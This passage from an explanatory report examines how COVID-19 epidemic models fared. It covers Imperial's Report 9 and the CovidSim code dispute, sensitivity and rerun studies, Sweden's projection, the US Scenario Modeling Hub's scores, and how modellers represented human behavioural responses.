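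The report then compared two strategies. The first, mitigation, slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus spreads until enough people are immune. The best version combined isolation, household quarantine and distancing by over-70s, mostly for three months. It halved deaths, to about 250,000, and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds, but that peak was still at least eight times what hospitals could provide.

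Suppression aims to push R below 1. In these runs, general distancing and school closures began when weekly intensive care admissions passed a trigger, which varied from 60 to 400 between runs, and stopped when admissions fell to a quarter of that number. With all four measures (general distancing replaced the separate rule for over-70s) and an R0 of 2.4, simulated deaths over two years ranged from 8,700 to 39,000, depending on the trigger. Distancing was in force for more than 70% of that time. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

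They did not model the lockdown that began a week later. Even their strictest policy reduced contacts at work by only a quarter.

### The quality of the code

Nobody outside the team could inspect the code when the report came out. Engineers from Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, helped Imperial restructure it. The new version appeared on GitHub in April, but the original program stayed private.

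According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the software behind the report ran to about 15,000 lines, much of it without explanatory comments. One British newspaper report called it "a buggy mess". Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020) summarised a more specific complaint from a reviewer who used the pseudonym Sue Denim. The reviewer found that two runs with the same inputs and random seed gave different outputs, when they should have been identical. Users reported one case on GitHub in which a run that started from a saved file differed from one that did not, apparently because the program had set up its random numbers incorrectly.

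This is a real fault, but it probably had little effect on the conclusions. CovidSim already gives different results with different seeds. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that changing the seed moved total deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. A bug that only acts like an unplanned change of seed can't turn 250,000 deaths into 25,000. Such a bug does make the program harder to test, because a programmer who sees a changed result can't tell whether a new mistake or chance caused it.

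In a reply carried by Medical Brief, Imperial rejected "partisan reviews" and said that "epidemiology is not a branch of computer science". It argued that the case for lockdown rested not on any mathematical model but on a scientific consensus that the virus spread easily and killed more than 0.5% of the people it infected. That is fair for the estimate of 510,000 deaths, which follows from a few inputs, but less fair for the comparisons between policies, because nobody could have worked out by hand what closing schools would add to household quarantine.

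Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then checked whether someone outside Imperial could obtain the published results. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a scheme in which reviewers rerun the code behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen's output was identical to what Ferguson had obtained from the restructured code, and it differed from the figures in Report 9 mostly by less than 5%. Small differences were to be expected, because the new version averaged ten runs, used an open population data set and assigned people to schools and workplaces differently. Eglen didn't review the epidemiology.

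His certificate covers the restructured code, so it doesn't show whether the original program produced the March figures. Edeling and colleagues obtained that program and reproduced the results of Report 9 exactly, but only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They couldn't reproduce them on a Linux machine, and they didn't investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version. So the original program did produce the published figures, but its results depended on which computer ran it, which should not happen.

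The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's own compartmental model provided better evidence that CovidSim had no serious bug. Ferguson says the two models gave very similar results. Both teams drew on planning assumptions that the government's advisers had agreed on, so the similarity doesn't test those assumptions.

The claim that bad code had produced the conclusions of Report 9 therefore failed. Bill Mitchell of the British Computer Society told Times Higher Education that there was "no credible evidence" of major problems with the code, though he thought the episode had exposed weaknesses in how academics write and review software. The complaint about secrecy was justified, because government advisers had been discussing CovidSim's results since 20 February, about two months before outsiders could read any version of the program. Imperial was not unusual, however. According to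 Ferguson, independent groups seldom review the code of epidemic models, and peer review rarely covers it.

### How far the results depended on the inputs

Edeling and colleagues examined how much CovidSim's results would change if its inputs were somewhat wrong. They picked 60 of the 940 inputs as potentially important, with advice from the Imperial team, and then used exploratory runs to find the 19 with a noticeable effect. They varied each of these 19 within a range based on data or expert opinion, treating every value in the range as equally likely.

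Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 inputs would have taken 3¹⁹ runs, or more than a billion. The researchers instead used an adaptive method that starts with a single value for every input, fits a polynomial to the model's output, and adds new values for whichever input the polynomial predicts worst. This took about 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, both of which included all four suppression measures. The first scenario had an R0 of 2.4 and started distancing and school closures at 60 intensive-care cases a week, while the second had an R0 of 2.6 and started them at 400.

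They divided up the responsibility for the spread in the results with Sobol indices. The first-order index of an input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[q | xᵢ]) / Var(q)

where q is the output, here cumulative deaths, and xᵢ is the value of the input. To find the numerator, an analyst fixes xᵢ, averages the output over all the other inputs, repeats this for each possible value of xᵢ, and calculates the variance of the averages. The index is the share of the total variance that comes from that input alone. Suppose that deaths rise by 3,000 for each step in one input and by 1,000 for each step in another, and that both inputs vary independently by the same number of steps. Variance depends on squares, so the contributions are in the ratio 9 to 1 and the indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

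In CovidSim, the first-order indices of the three most influential inputs (the latent period, the effect of distancing and the delay before isolation) added up to roughly 50% of the variance in the model's output in the first scenario and 67% in the second. The latent period had the most influence at first, but the two inputs about the response to the epidemic soon mattered more. The first-order indices of all 19 inputs accounted for a little under 80% of the variance in the first scenario and about 90% in the second. The rest came from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

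The number of inputs, 940, is therefore weak evidence about how reliable the model was. A more useful criticism is that one of the three inputs that mattered most was the team's guess about behaviour. Ferguson accepts that Report 9 had limited sensitivity analysis, because the model was slow and time was short. He says that with more time the team would have tried a wider range of assumptions about distancing and household quarantine.

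A Sobol index depends on the range an analyst gives each input, and some of these ranges were arbitrary. Edeling and colleagues admit that where they varied an input by 20%, they might as well have chosen 15%. They therefore also calculated how much the model magnified whatever uncertainty they put in. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and their amplification ratio is

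average coefficient of variation of the outputs / average coefficient of variation of the inputs

The average relative uncertainty was 0.195 for the inputs. For the outputs, it was 0.610 in the first scenario and 0.387 in the second, about 3.1 and 2.0 times as large. At those ratios, a 10% uncertainty in the inputs would become roughly 30% or 20% in the projected deaths.

The abstract expresses the larger ratio as "up to 300%", which a hasty reader could take to mean that the projections were wrong by 300%. Exponential growth magnifies small differences in any epidemic model, so amplification doesn't point to a defect in the code. For example, if each person infects 2.64 others instead of 2.4, a 10% difference, there are 77% more new cases after six rounds of infection, or about 39 days. The ratio was higher in the first scenario partly because strict control kept the average number of deaths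 low, so a few bad runs made a large relative difference.

The new runs do show that a single number was a poor summary. For the first scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few gave five or six times Report 9's figure. In both scenarios, the run with Report 9's own values lay near the bottom of the range that held the middle 68% of results. In the second, that run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200. A minister who saw only Report 9's figure would have been too optimistic about what suppression could achieve, so this criticism of the report is valid.

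Even these wider ranges didn't cover actual UK deaths, which were well above the range in the first scenario. The second scenario came closer but still didn't describe them well. In both, the simulated epidemic took off too late. Edeling and colleagues point out that Report 9 never claimed its parameters would match the deaths of the coming months. Its main messages were that a country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

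Edeling and colleagues also held R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, and both turned out to be wrong for Britain. Ferguson's team later estimated R0 at 2.8 to 3. By 22 March, weekly admissions to intensive care had already passed 400, the highest trigger in Report 9, so the country was acting later than in any of the report's suppression scenarios. Replacing the triggers with estimates from real data hardly improved the results, so R0 and the start date are the likelier causes of the error. If a scenario is wrong, varying the other inputs can produce a wide range of predictions that still excludes the actual outcome.

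The case against mitigation survives all of this much better than the suppression figures do. Projected hospital admissions are proportional to the share of infections that need a hospital. Ferguson says that this share was nearer 3% than the assumed 4.4% in the first wave. Scaling the result down accordingly still leaves critical care at more than five times its capacity. (Patients also spent less time in intensive care than the team had assumed, which would lower the figure further.)

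### Rerunning the model with hindsight

Rice and colleagues used CovidSim's restructured code and the original input files, which Ferguson's team supplied, to examine what the government could have learned from the model in March. They concluded that the model could have produced a good forecast and that closing schools could increase deaths.

For the forecast, Rice and colleagues started the simulated epidemic earlier, so that it reached about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and tried several values of R0. The simulated deaths followed the real ones best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5. They wrote that CovidSim "would have produced a good forecast" with a value of about 3.5. Nobody had that value in early March, and they say that not having it was not a failure of the model. Because they obtained it from the same deaths that the model was supposed to forecast, the exercise was a calibration. They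 also acknowledge that changing other parameters could have made the model fit the same data, so the match doesn't establish that R0 was 3.5.

Their finding about schools was already in the tables of Report 9. With an R0 of 2.4, the best mitigation policy reduced deaths by 49%. Adding school and university closures lowered the reduction to about 29%, raising deaths from roughly 260,000 to 360,000. Adding general distancing to isolation and household quarantine had a similar effect, lowering the reduction from 31% to between 13% and 19%.

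Rice and colleagues traced how this happens. While schools are open, the virus spreads among young people, who rarely die of it, and many of them are immune by the time over-70s resume their normal contacts. Closing the schools prevents much of this first wave. When they reopen, the virus spreads among the young, and many people are still infectious a month later, when the over-70s stop keeping their distance. This causes a third, deadlier wave. Children could also infect relatives at home, but Rice and colleagues found that even an extremely high rate of infection there made little difference to the result.

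The result depends on what happens after the three months. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, called the scenario "specific, and probably unrealistic" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, because the government was already bringing measures back in response to the second wave. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick did not dispute the basic science, but objected that every simulation lifted the measures completely after three months and then let a second wave spread uncontrolled. He noted that the paper mentions this and criticised the press release for leaving it out.

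Report 9's suppression runs show how much the objection matters. In these runs, distancing and school closures resumed whenever intensive-care admissions rose again. With an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 100 cases, adding school closures to the other three measures reduced deaths over two years from 87,000 to 13,000. In the same model, therefore, closing schools either adds about 100,000 deaths or prevents 74,000, depending mainly on whether the government is willing to close them again. Neither set of runs includes a vaccine, which would favour any policy that postponed infections until it arrived.

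The finding still has some value. Paul McKeigue, another Edinburgh professor, thought it highlighted what few people had appreciated in March, that without a vaccine a lockdown mostly delays deaths. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* later modelled 74 countries using the real dates of closures and data from 2020 to 2022. Its median estimates were that closures increased COVID-19 deaths by 7% in the UK and reduced them by 73% in Thailand. Rice and colleagues also found an increase for the UK, but theirs was far larger, at about 40% in the mitigation runs, and the 7% estimate is itself counterfactual.

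### What rerunning a model leaves untested

Rice and colleagues wrote that their study had "independently validated and verified" the model behind Report 9. An Imperial spokesperson welcomed the study as confirmation that the team's work had been "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". Keeling found it reassuring that someone had confirmed the results of a complex simulation, but he couldn't tell whether Rice and colleagues had examined its assumptions or only rerun the code.

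Rerunning the code can't reveal a wrong assumption, because every run includes it. Report 9 assumed that children were as easy to infect as adults, since there were no data on this yet. Ferguson told the inquiry that this was wrong for children under 14 in the first wave, and that the report had therefore probably overestimated how much closing schools, especially primary schools, would reduce transmission. Eglen could reproduce the tables almost perfectly without finding this error. The school closure result that Rice and colleagues explained also depends on how much children spread the virus, so their explanation could be correct for the model and still exaggerate the effect in a real country.

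Validation would have needed evidence from outside the model, and the Edinburgh study contains one small example. In the runs that fitted deaths best, about 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, while antibody surveys at the time suggested about 5%. Rice and colleagues noted that many deaths had occurred in care homes, which the version of CovidSim behind Report 9 did not represent, and that antibody tests may have missed some past infections. Either could explain the gap. But a model that matches the number of deaths with twice as many infections as the surveys found may have the wrong fatality rate or the wrong people catching the virus, and the curve of deaths alone would not reveal the error.

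## How did the models fare against later events?

Nearly two thirds of the published studies that used COVID-19 ABMs report no validation, so we can't say how most of these models fared against later events. For a few others, we can compare a team's projection with what happened.

### How many studies tested their models

*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful* searched four databases in January 2024 for English-language articles and conference papers that simulated COVID-19 spreading between individuals. It found 902 records and kept 536 studies. Two people independently read each study and recorded which of nine criteria it met, such as sharing code or involving the officials who might use the results.

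About 49% of the studies reported calibration, 39% sensitivity analysis, 35% validation and 13% verification. Only 12 studies (2.24%) described a framework that combined all four. The figure for verification is probably too low, because many programmers routinely check their code and don't mention it. The figure for validation may be too high, because the reviewers recorded what each study reported, and common kinds of evaluation included comparing the output with observed data or with another model. Such a comparison wouldn't meet the stricter definition of validation if the team had already used the data for fitting. The counts also don't show how many models passed the tests.

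Two thirds of the studies stated that policymakers or other decision-makers could use their results. The reviewers compared these studies with the rest.

| | Claimed policy use (354 studies) | Made no such claim (182 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported any evaluation | 80% | 69% |
| Reported validation | 41% | 24% |
| Involved stakeholders | 17% | 7% |
| Shared their code | 39% | 45% |
| Built on an existing model | 34% | 42% |

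Studies meant to influence policy reported validation more often than others, but 59% of them still reported none. The share of all studies reporting validation rose from 22% of those published in 2020 to 43% of those published in 2023, by which time governments had already made most of their decisions about closures. Of all the studies, 41% shared their code.

The two readers of each study agreed on 74% of entries on average, and a senior researcher settled the rest. Because the entries depended so much on judgement, small differences between the percentages mean little. The gap of 6 percentage points in code sharing could easily be chance, but the gap of 17 points in validation is harder to attribute to chance. The review also left out preprints and institutional reports, where some of the most influential early results appeared. The earliest study it includes came out on 20 May 2020, two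 months after Report 9.

### Sweden

In the spring of 2020, Sweden closed its upper secondary schools and universities but otherwise relied mostly on advice. A team that included Peter Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin of Uppsala University simulated all 10.09 million residents, using a model based on the general design of CovidSim. In April, the team projected that the current policy would lead to about 96,000 deaths before 1 July, with a 95% range of 52,000 to 183,000. The team expected demand for intensive care to peak in the first half of May at more than 40 times Sweden's pre-pandemic number of beds.

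Sweden did not impose strict closures, and *The COVID-19 Long-Term Care situation in Sweden* (Szebehely, 2020) reports just over 5,500 deaths by mid-July. The central projection was about 17 times too high, and even the bottom of the range was more than nine times too high. The news site The Local reported that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked in April at more than 500. The country had roughly that many intensive care beds at the start.

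The range missed by so much partly because, for deaths, it reflected only the uncertainty in the fatality rate, which the team took from Chinese data. It did not allow for people behaving differently from the agents. In the model, students stayed at home, 90% of people with symptoms isolated, over-70s cut their contacts at work and in the community by 75%, and everybody else carried on as before.

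The team's check on the model could not have revealed this. The team set the transmission rate using data from 21 March to 6 April, in some runs by matching the growth in Swedish deaths, and then described the parameters as "validated" against Swedish death rates from the same 17 days. Most people who died in that period had probably caught the virus by mid-March, so the data contained little information about how Swedes behaved after that.

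Kasson acknowledged the miss in July. In Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020), he said that the team had expected many more deaths and hospital admissions, and he attributed the difference to voluntary precautions. Kamerlin cited studies of people's movements which indicated that at least a third of the population had reduced its exposure at work and in social situations. (Some may have done so because of projections like this one.)

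A revised version of the model appeared in *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020). Its runs came closest to reported deaths when a large part of the population isolated voluntarily. According to UVA Health, the University of Virginia's health system, voluntary isolation reduced the projected demand for intensive care from 40 times the available beds to five times. That was still far above the real peak. The paper suggests that doctors considered patients' chances of survival before admitting them, so that many people died without entering intensive care. This is plausible and consistent with Szebehely's finding that 47% of those who died were care home residents.

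Both explanations may well be right, but Kasson and Kamerlin added them after seeing the outcome. A model that matches April's deaths after its modelers add voluntary isolation has been calibrated to those deaths. The movement data are better evidence because they come from outside the model.

Covasim did much better in its three-month Seattle test, but that test was easier because the team had fitted the model to data that included the weeks after residents changed their behaviour. Covasim became one of the most widely reused models, and 30 of the 536 studies in the review built on it. Its Seattle result doesn't validate it for the other places and questions in those studies.

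### How to score a projection whose conditions may not hold

The Swedish team could reply that it had modelled only the official measures, while people in Sweden also took voluntary ones. Modellers often defend a missed projection this way, saying it was only a scenario. This is sometimes true, so a fair assessment has to separate errors in the scenario's stated conditions from errors in the model.

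These errors can also cancel out. Suppose a team projects 1,000 deaths if 80% of adults accept a vaccine, but only 70% accept it and 1,000 people die. The projection matches the death toll, but the model was too pessimistic, because it would have projected more than 1,000 deaths at 70% acceptance.

Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two errors in the projections of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. They first asked whether the scenarios had covered the right possibilities. The hub had set a low and a high value for each factor, usually hoping that the real value would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 factors in the published rounds against later data, and the real value fell between the two for 14 of those 19.

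They then selected the scenarios that had come closest to reality. If an unanticipated variant came to cause more than half of US infections, they discarded all the later weeks of that round. This removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks.

Several early rounds specified how far people would comply with distancing and similar measures. Howerton and colleagues could not check these assumptions because they found no data detailed enough to show which had come true, so they treated them all as realistic. If people complied less than a scenario assumed, the resulting error would count against the models.

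To compare projections, they used a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a range from l to u, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range)

where the second term is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 points for each unit by which the range misses. Suppose a team projects 800 to 1,200 hospital admissions and the real number is 1,250. The score is 400 + 40 × 50 = 2,400. A more cautious team that projected 600 to 1,400 would score only 800, and lower is better. A team can't win by being vague, however, because a range of 0 to 5,000 would score 5,000. The full version, the weighted interval score, combines 11 ranges of different widths with the error of the central estimate.

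### What the hub's scores showed

The individual models' 95% ranges were far too narrow. For the typical model, they contained the actual outcome only about 40% of the time for cases and 42% for hospital admissions and deaths.

The hub also combined the models into an ensemble, whose ranges contained the outcome 78% to 80% of the time. The description in the paper's abstract, "near target levels", is generous, since outcomes fell outside the range about four times as often as they should have, but this was still a large improvement. The ensemble scored best in 19 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds), more often than any single model, and was among the best three in 39.

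Much of this improvement probably comes from how the hub combined the projections. It averaged the teams' probabilities. If one team expects 100 to 200 deaths and another expects 300 to 400, this gives a range of roughly 100 to 400, which preserves their disagreement. Averaging the ends of the two ranges would give 200 to 300, where neither team expects the outcome to be. From the fourth round onwards, the hub also dropped the most extreme values before averaging.

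The ensemble scored better than a simple projection that the current level would continue, by 39% for hospital admissions, 46% for cases and 58% for deaths. It did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, though those used more recent data for most of the weeks compared. The ensemble was also poor at predicting changes of direction. It correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the weeks when numbers rose, for which hospitals most need a warning, it had projected a rise only 24% of the time.

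These results provide little evidence about ABMs in particular. Of the 13 contributing models, most were compartmental and only two were agent-based, one of them from the University of Florida. Howerton and colleagues did not compare the two types.

### When "it was only a scenario" is a good defence

The defence fails for the hub's projections of the Delta variant in the summer of 2021. The scenarios in both Delta rounds included a realistic range for how easily the variant spread, and one round also had a realistic range for vaccination. The projections still missed the timing and size of the wave, and the ensemble's scores were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people who relaxed their precautions during the early-summer lull. Since the scenarios' main conditions were about right, most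 of the error came from the models' other assumptions. The projections were still useful as a warning that cases were likely to surge again.

Sweden is a similar case. The projection was stated as conditional on the government's policy, and the government broadly kept to that policy. But the projection also assumed that most adults would carry on as before, which turned out to be wrong, and the team hadn't presented this as a condition of the result. The team wrote that 96,000 deaths "can be expected" and urged prompt action. It also said that any serious error in the data, or in what scientists knew about the virus, would show up as a gap between the projections and events, so the projection could be tested, and it failed by the team's own standard.

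The defence is much stronger if the modellers named the condition beforehand, the condition then failed, and rerunning the model with the real conditions gives the right answer. Howerton and colleagues recommend adding such reruns to their own method. A rerun only counts as a test if the modellers change nothing else. The Edinburgh rerun of CovidSim doesn't qualify, because it matched British deaths after the physicists had chosen R0 to fit them.

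### Florida's Omicron projection

The University of Florida's ABM shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Pillai, Toh and colleagues (2024) describe its development frankly in *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida*. They started from their own dengue model, removed the mosquitoes and rebuilt the simulated population as 20.5 million people, using data on Florida's households, schools and workplaces. In December 2021 they joined the Scenario Modeling Hub for its eleventh round, which covered the new Omicron variant.

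The hub required every team to use certain shared assumptions so that it could compare the results. The Florida team therefore had to model Omicron as less transmissible and more severe than in its earlier work. The assumptions also disrupted the model's calibration, and the team struggled to recalibrate it before the deadline. Its projected wave came too late, with too few cases and too many severe outcomes.

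Pillai and colleagues attribute the miss largely to the assumptions they had to adopt. But the same round was one of the hub's best. Howerton and colleagues found that its scenarios had bracketed Omicron's real properties, and that the ensemble followed the weekly course of the epidemic particularly well, beating the four-week forecasts for cases and hospital admissions. Since a group of models did well with the same assumptions, those assumptions can't fully explain the miss.

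The team's later changes to the model suggest other causes. To reproduce the Omicron wave, the team had the variant arrive earlier and spread into the state faster, let immunity fade so that more people could catch the virus again, and assumed that testing detected fewer mild infections. It also replaced Florida's reported deaths, which it had found unreliable, with excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year). The revised model matched the timing and height of the wave, and some of its parameter values lay within the range the hub had considered. The original miss therefore came from a mixture of prescribed assumptions, missing processes and poor data, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

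The repaired model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team fitted behaviour in the model to reported cases. The model contains an index of how dangerous the public thinks the virus is. When the index rises above a household's tolerance for risk, the household's members avoid high-risk businesses and stop meeting less careful households. The team first set the index from mobile-phone data, which explained the epidemic through the summer of 2020 but not afterwards. They could find no replacement for the data, so they chose a value of the index for every two weeks that made the model follow reported cases.

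Pillai and colleagues concede that the index "in some sense" represents the residuals, or what the rest of the model can't explain. With about 26 adjustable values a year, a model can fit many case curves, whether or not its other parts are right. The team had some protection against this because it also compared the model with deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys, and because the index broadly matched the team's impression of how the public had behaved. But a projection needs future values of the index, which can't be obtained from past cases.

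The team had also given up on a formal Bayesian calibration, which matched easy targets such as the timing of peaks but failed to match deaths. Instead, the team adjusted the main parameters by hand. Pillai and colleagues suspect the main drawback was that they could no longer carry the uncertainty in those parameters into their forecasts.

By the next round, the model could reproduce Omicron much better, but not under the hub's assumptions, so the team did not take part. Pillai and colleagues propose that hubs should instead specify which observations every model must match before it contributes, and let each team choose its own assumptions. This would preserve real disagreement between experts, but Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that it might exclude some groups, because conventional compartmental models can't usually be compared with data on individuals.

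### Did forecasting fail?

Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, said of the projections he had received by May 2020, "They were all wrong." John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner later made the same complaint in a journal article titled "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed". According to the review *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful*, they pointed to large gaps between projections and outcomes. In partial reply, the review notes that the Forecast Hub improved accuracy by combining many models, communicated uncertainty more clearly, and informed official guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

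The Scenario Modeling Hub's record partly supports the claim that the models failed. The typical single model's ranges missed the actual outcome more often than not, and the models also failed to foresee rises. But it is too strong to say that the ensemble failed, because it was clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

The complaint applies less directly to ABMs, because only nine of the 536 studies in the review tried to forecast. Most compared policies or behaviours, and for that purpose the difference between two scenarios can matter more than the accuracy of either. Howerton and colleagues make this point about their own hub, whose projections informed the US decision to recommend boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the hub's scenarios were accurate. That would require a good estimate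 of what would have happened under the policy the government did not choose.

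## Where did the rules for human behaviour come from?

Modellers mostly wrote the rules from judgement because they had very little data on how people behave in an epidemic. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, cite a review of studies from 2010 to 2015 in which only about 15% used data to set or test the link between an epidemic and people's behaviour. Perra, Balcan and colleagues (2011) had already warned, in *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models*, that models without this link could work very well in mild epidemics but would be of limited use once knowledge of the disease changed how people lived.

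COVID-19 modellers handled behaviour in two main ways. Some set simulated people's compliance in advance, and others wrote rules that made them respond to events, such as a rise in deaths.

### Compliance fixed in advance

With fixed compliance, the modeller enters a number for each measure, such as Report 9's assumption that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate. That number stays the same however many people die. Douven's *Pandemics and Flexible Lockdowns* describes a small simulated village where each resident stays at home with probability w each day and otherwise visits one place. A lockdown raises w and a reopening lowers it. Douven notes that w may also rise because people fear the virus, or fall because they stop obeying the rules. A modeller who uses fixed compliance has to guess these changes and enter them by hand.

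Fixed compliance is good enough for some questions. A modeller can run a policy at 60%, 70% and 80% compliance and report how much compliance it needs, without predicting how much it will get. Fixed compliance works less well for projecting deaths over several months. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that Imperial's international model and many other transmission models tended to overestimate transmission substantially, even within the first four weeks of a forecast, probably because people and governments react when things get worse, which fixed compliance leaves out.

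### A rule that responds to deaths

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added a simple response to a compartmental model. They multiplied the normal rate of transmission by

1 / (1 + (d/c)ᵏ)

where d is the current number of deaths per day, c is the number of daily deaths at which transmission halves, and k sets how sharply people react. In one of their examples, the population is 10 million, R0 is 3, 1% of infections are fatal and c is 50. With k = 1, and while nearly everybody is still susceptible, the rule gives these values:

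| Deaths per day | Transmission, as a share of normal | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 33% | 1 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.6 |

Without the rule, this epidemic would have one large peak of more than 3,000 deaths a day and would decline only when too few people were left to infect. With the rule, deaths climb to about 100 a day and stay near that level, because people cut their contacts further when deaths rise, which pushes R below 1, and relax when deaths fall, which pushes R above 1. Setting R to 1 gives the height of the plateau, c × (R0 − 1)^(1/k). A hundred deaths a day correspond to about 10,000 infections a day, so the virus infects only 3% of the population in a month and the plateau can last a long time.

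The same rule can also produce waves, because people die weeks after they catch the virus. While deaths are still low, people carry on as normal and infections multiply. Deaths then rise quickly past 100 a day and people stay at home. Infections soon fall, but deaths remain high for weeks, so people stay at home longer than they would if they were responding to current infections. When deaths drop, people go out again and the next wave begins. Weitz and colleagues varied the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days, and the waves grew larger as the delay increased.

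The rule implies that people keep cutting their contacts until deaths peak. But Google's movement data for 17 US states showed that, in all but New York and Washington, people began to move around more while deaths were still rising. Weitz and colleagues then added fatigue, which leads people to go out again, and lasting precautions such as masks, which make each contact safer. The extended model reproduced the pattern, but they had chosen the additions after seeing the data, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

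### What surveys, diaries and phones can show

Modellers can base rules for behaviour on surveys. *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (2024) describes a model built on a worldwide survey of behaviour during the pandemic, and states that many earlier behaviour models "hardly relate to empirical data". But survey answers vary between countries and over time. In *Individual risk perception and empirical social structures shape the dynamics*, the share of people who believed that masks were ineffective varied greatly across 23 countries and 13 survey rounds. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* reports that people's sensitivity to the state of the epidemic changed with cumulative deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. A rule that fits one country in April may therefore be wrong for its neighbour, or for the same country in October. People may also claim to be more careful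 than they are.

In a contact diary, volunteers list everybody they met on a given day. These data are closer to what a model needs, and they could distinguish between the two compliance models described earlier, which fitted the same epidemic curve but implied opposite policies. However, volunteers forget brief encounters, and careful people may be more willing to take part. A diary also doesn't record why somebody met fewer people.

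Mobile phones record the movements of far more people, but a modeller has to convert movement into contacts. Gozzi and colleagues assumed that if movement falls by 40%, contacts fall to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of normal, because two people must both be out to meet. They acknowledge that nobody really knows how to make this conversion. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, people moved much less in March and April 2020, so the model that used phone data estimated early on that R was below 1, but cases and deaths went on to rise. Phone data also don't show whether people wear masks or open windows. And because the data cover only the past, Gozzi and colleagues had to assume in their forecasts that movement would stay at its latest level.

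Modellers can instead infer the behavioural response from the epidemic itself. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) do this using hospital admissions in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*. The inferred response may then include the effects of other changes, such as a new variant or a change in reporting. In simulation experiments, *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* found that estimates of behaviour parameters were biased in the early stages of a pandemic, when governments have to make their first decisions.

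### Do responsive rules predict better?

In the largest comparison, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022, *Enhancing long-term forecasting*) collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts came from 61 models, were made between April 2020 and March 2021, and reached up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that did not simulate transmission did relatively well over the first few weeks, but mechanistic models were more accurate beyond four or five weeks. Several of the more accurate mechanistic models also made some allowance for future changes in behaviour or policy.

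This was only a correlation, so Rahmandad and colleagues built a small compartmental model, SEIRb, to test it. Its transmission rate is

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf)^γ

where β₀ is the normal rate, w is the effect of the weather, f is the risk of death as people currently perceive it, and α and γ set the strength of the response. Perceived risk follows actual deaths with a delay, which can be shorter when deaths rise than when they fall. Rahmandad and colleagues refitted the model for 53 states and territories on each of 46 Sundays, using only the data up to the day before, and projected deaths for up to 20 weeks.

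SEIRb beat the median of all the models and ranked second among individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. When Rahmandad and colleagues removed the response to deaths, the model did worse than the median and worse than most of the individual models. This response also explains why a forecast of no change beat many elaborate models. If people relax when deaths fall and take care when deaths rise, R keeps returning to 1, and deaths change little.

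This is good evidence that long-range forecasts need some allowance for changing behaviour. It is weaker evidence for this particular rule, because a model without a behavioural response has almost no way to end a wave except through immunity, so it is easy to beat. Rahmandad and colleagues also built SEIRb after the events and say they probably benefited from hindsight. Their analysis stops before vaccines and the Delta variant had much effect on deaths. Their rule doesn't separate government orders from voluntary caution, so it can't be used to estimate what an order adds. Only one of the 61 models was agent-based, so the comparison provides little evidence about ABMs.

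A model that leaves out people's response to deaths can also fit well and still give the wrong parameters. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted the same compartmental model with and without this response to the first wave in 19 US states and Washington, DC. The versions with a response fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places, as expected given their extra parameter. More importantly, the version without one gave a lower R0 in all 20, by a median of 1.26 compared with the main version with a response. It uses a single transmission rate for both the fast start and the cautious weeks that followed, so the fitted rate is too low for the start. It also overestimated the share of people who would eventually catch the virus, typically by about three percentage points. Pant and colleagues found the same two errors in artificial data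 for which they knew the right answers.

In New York, one of the two exceptions, residents changed their behaviour a great deal, but deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically, and the model without a behavioural response fitted better. The shape of a death curve is not a reliable guide to how people behaved. Fitting a single wave may also be too easy a test. In *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025), a model of New York City without behavioural changes fitted the first wave reasonably well but failed on the second.

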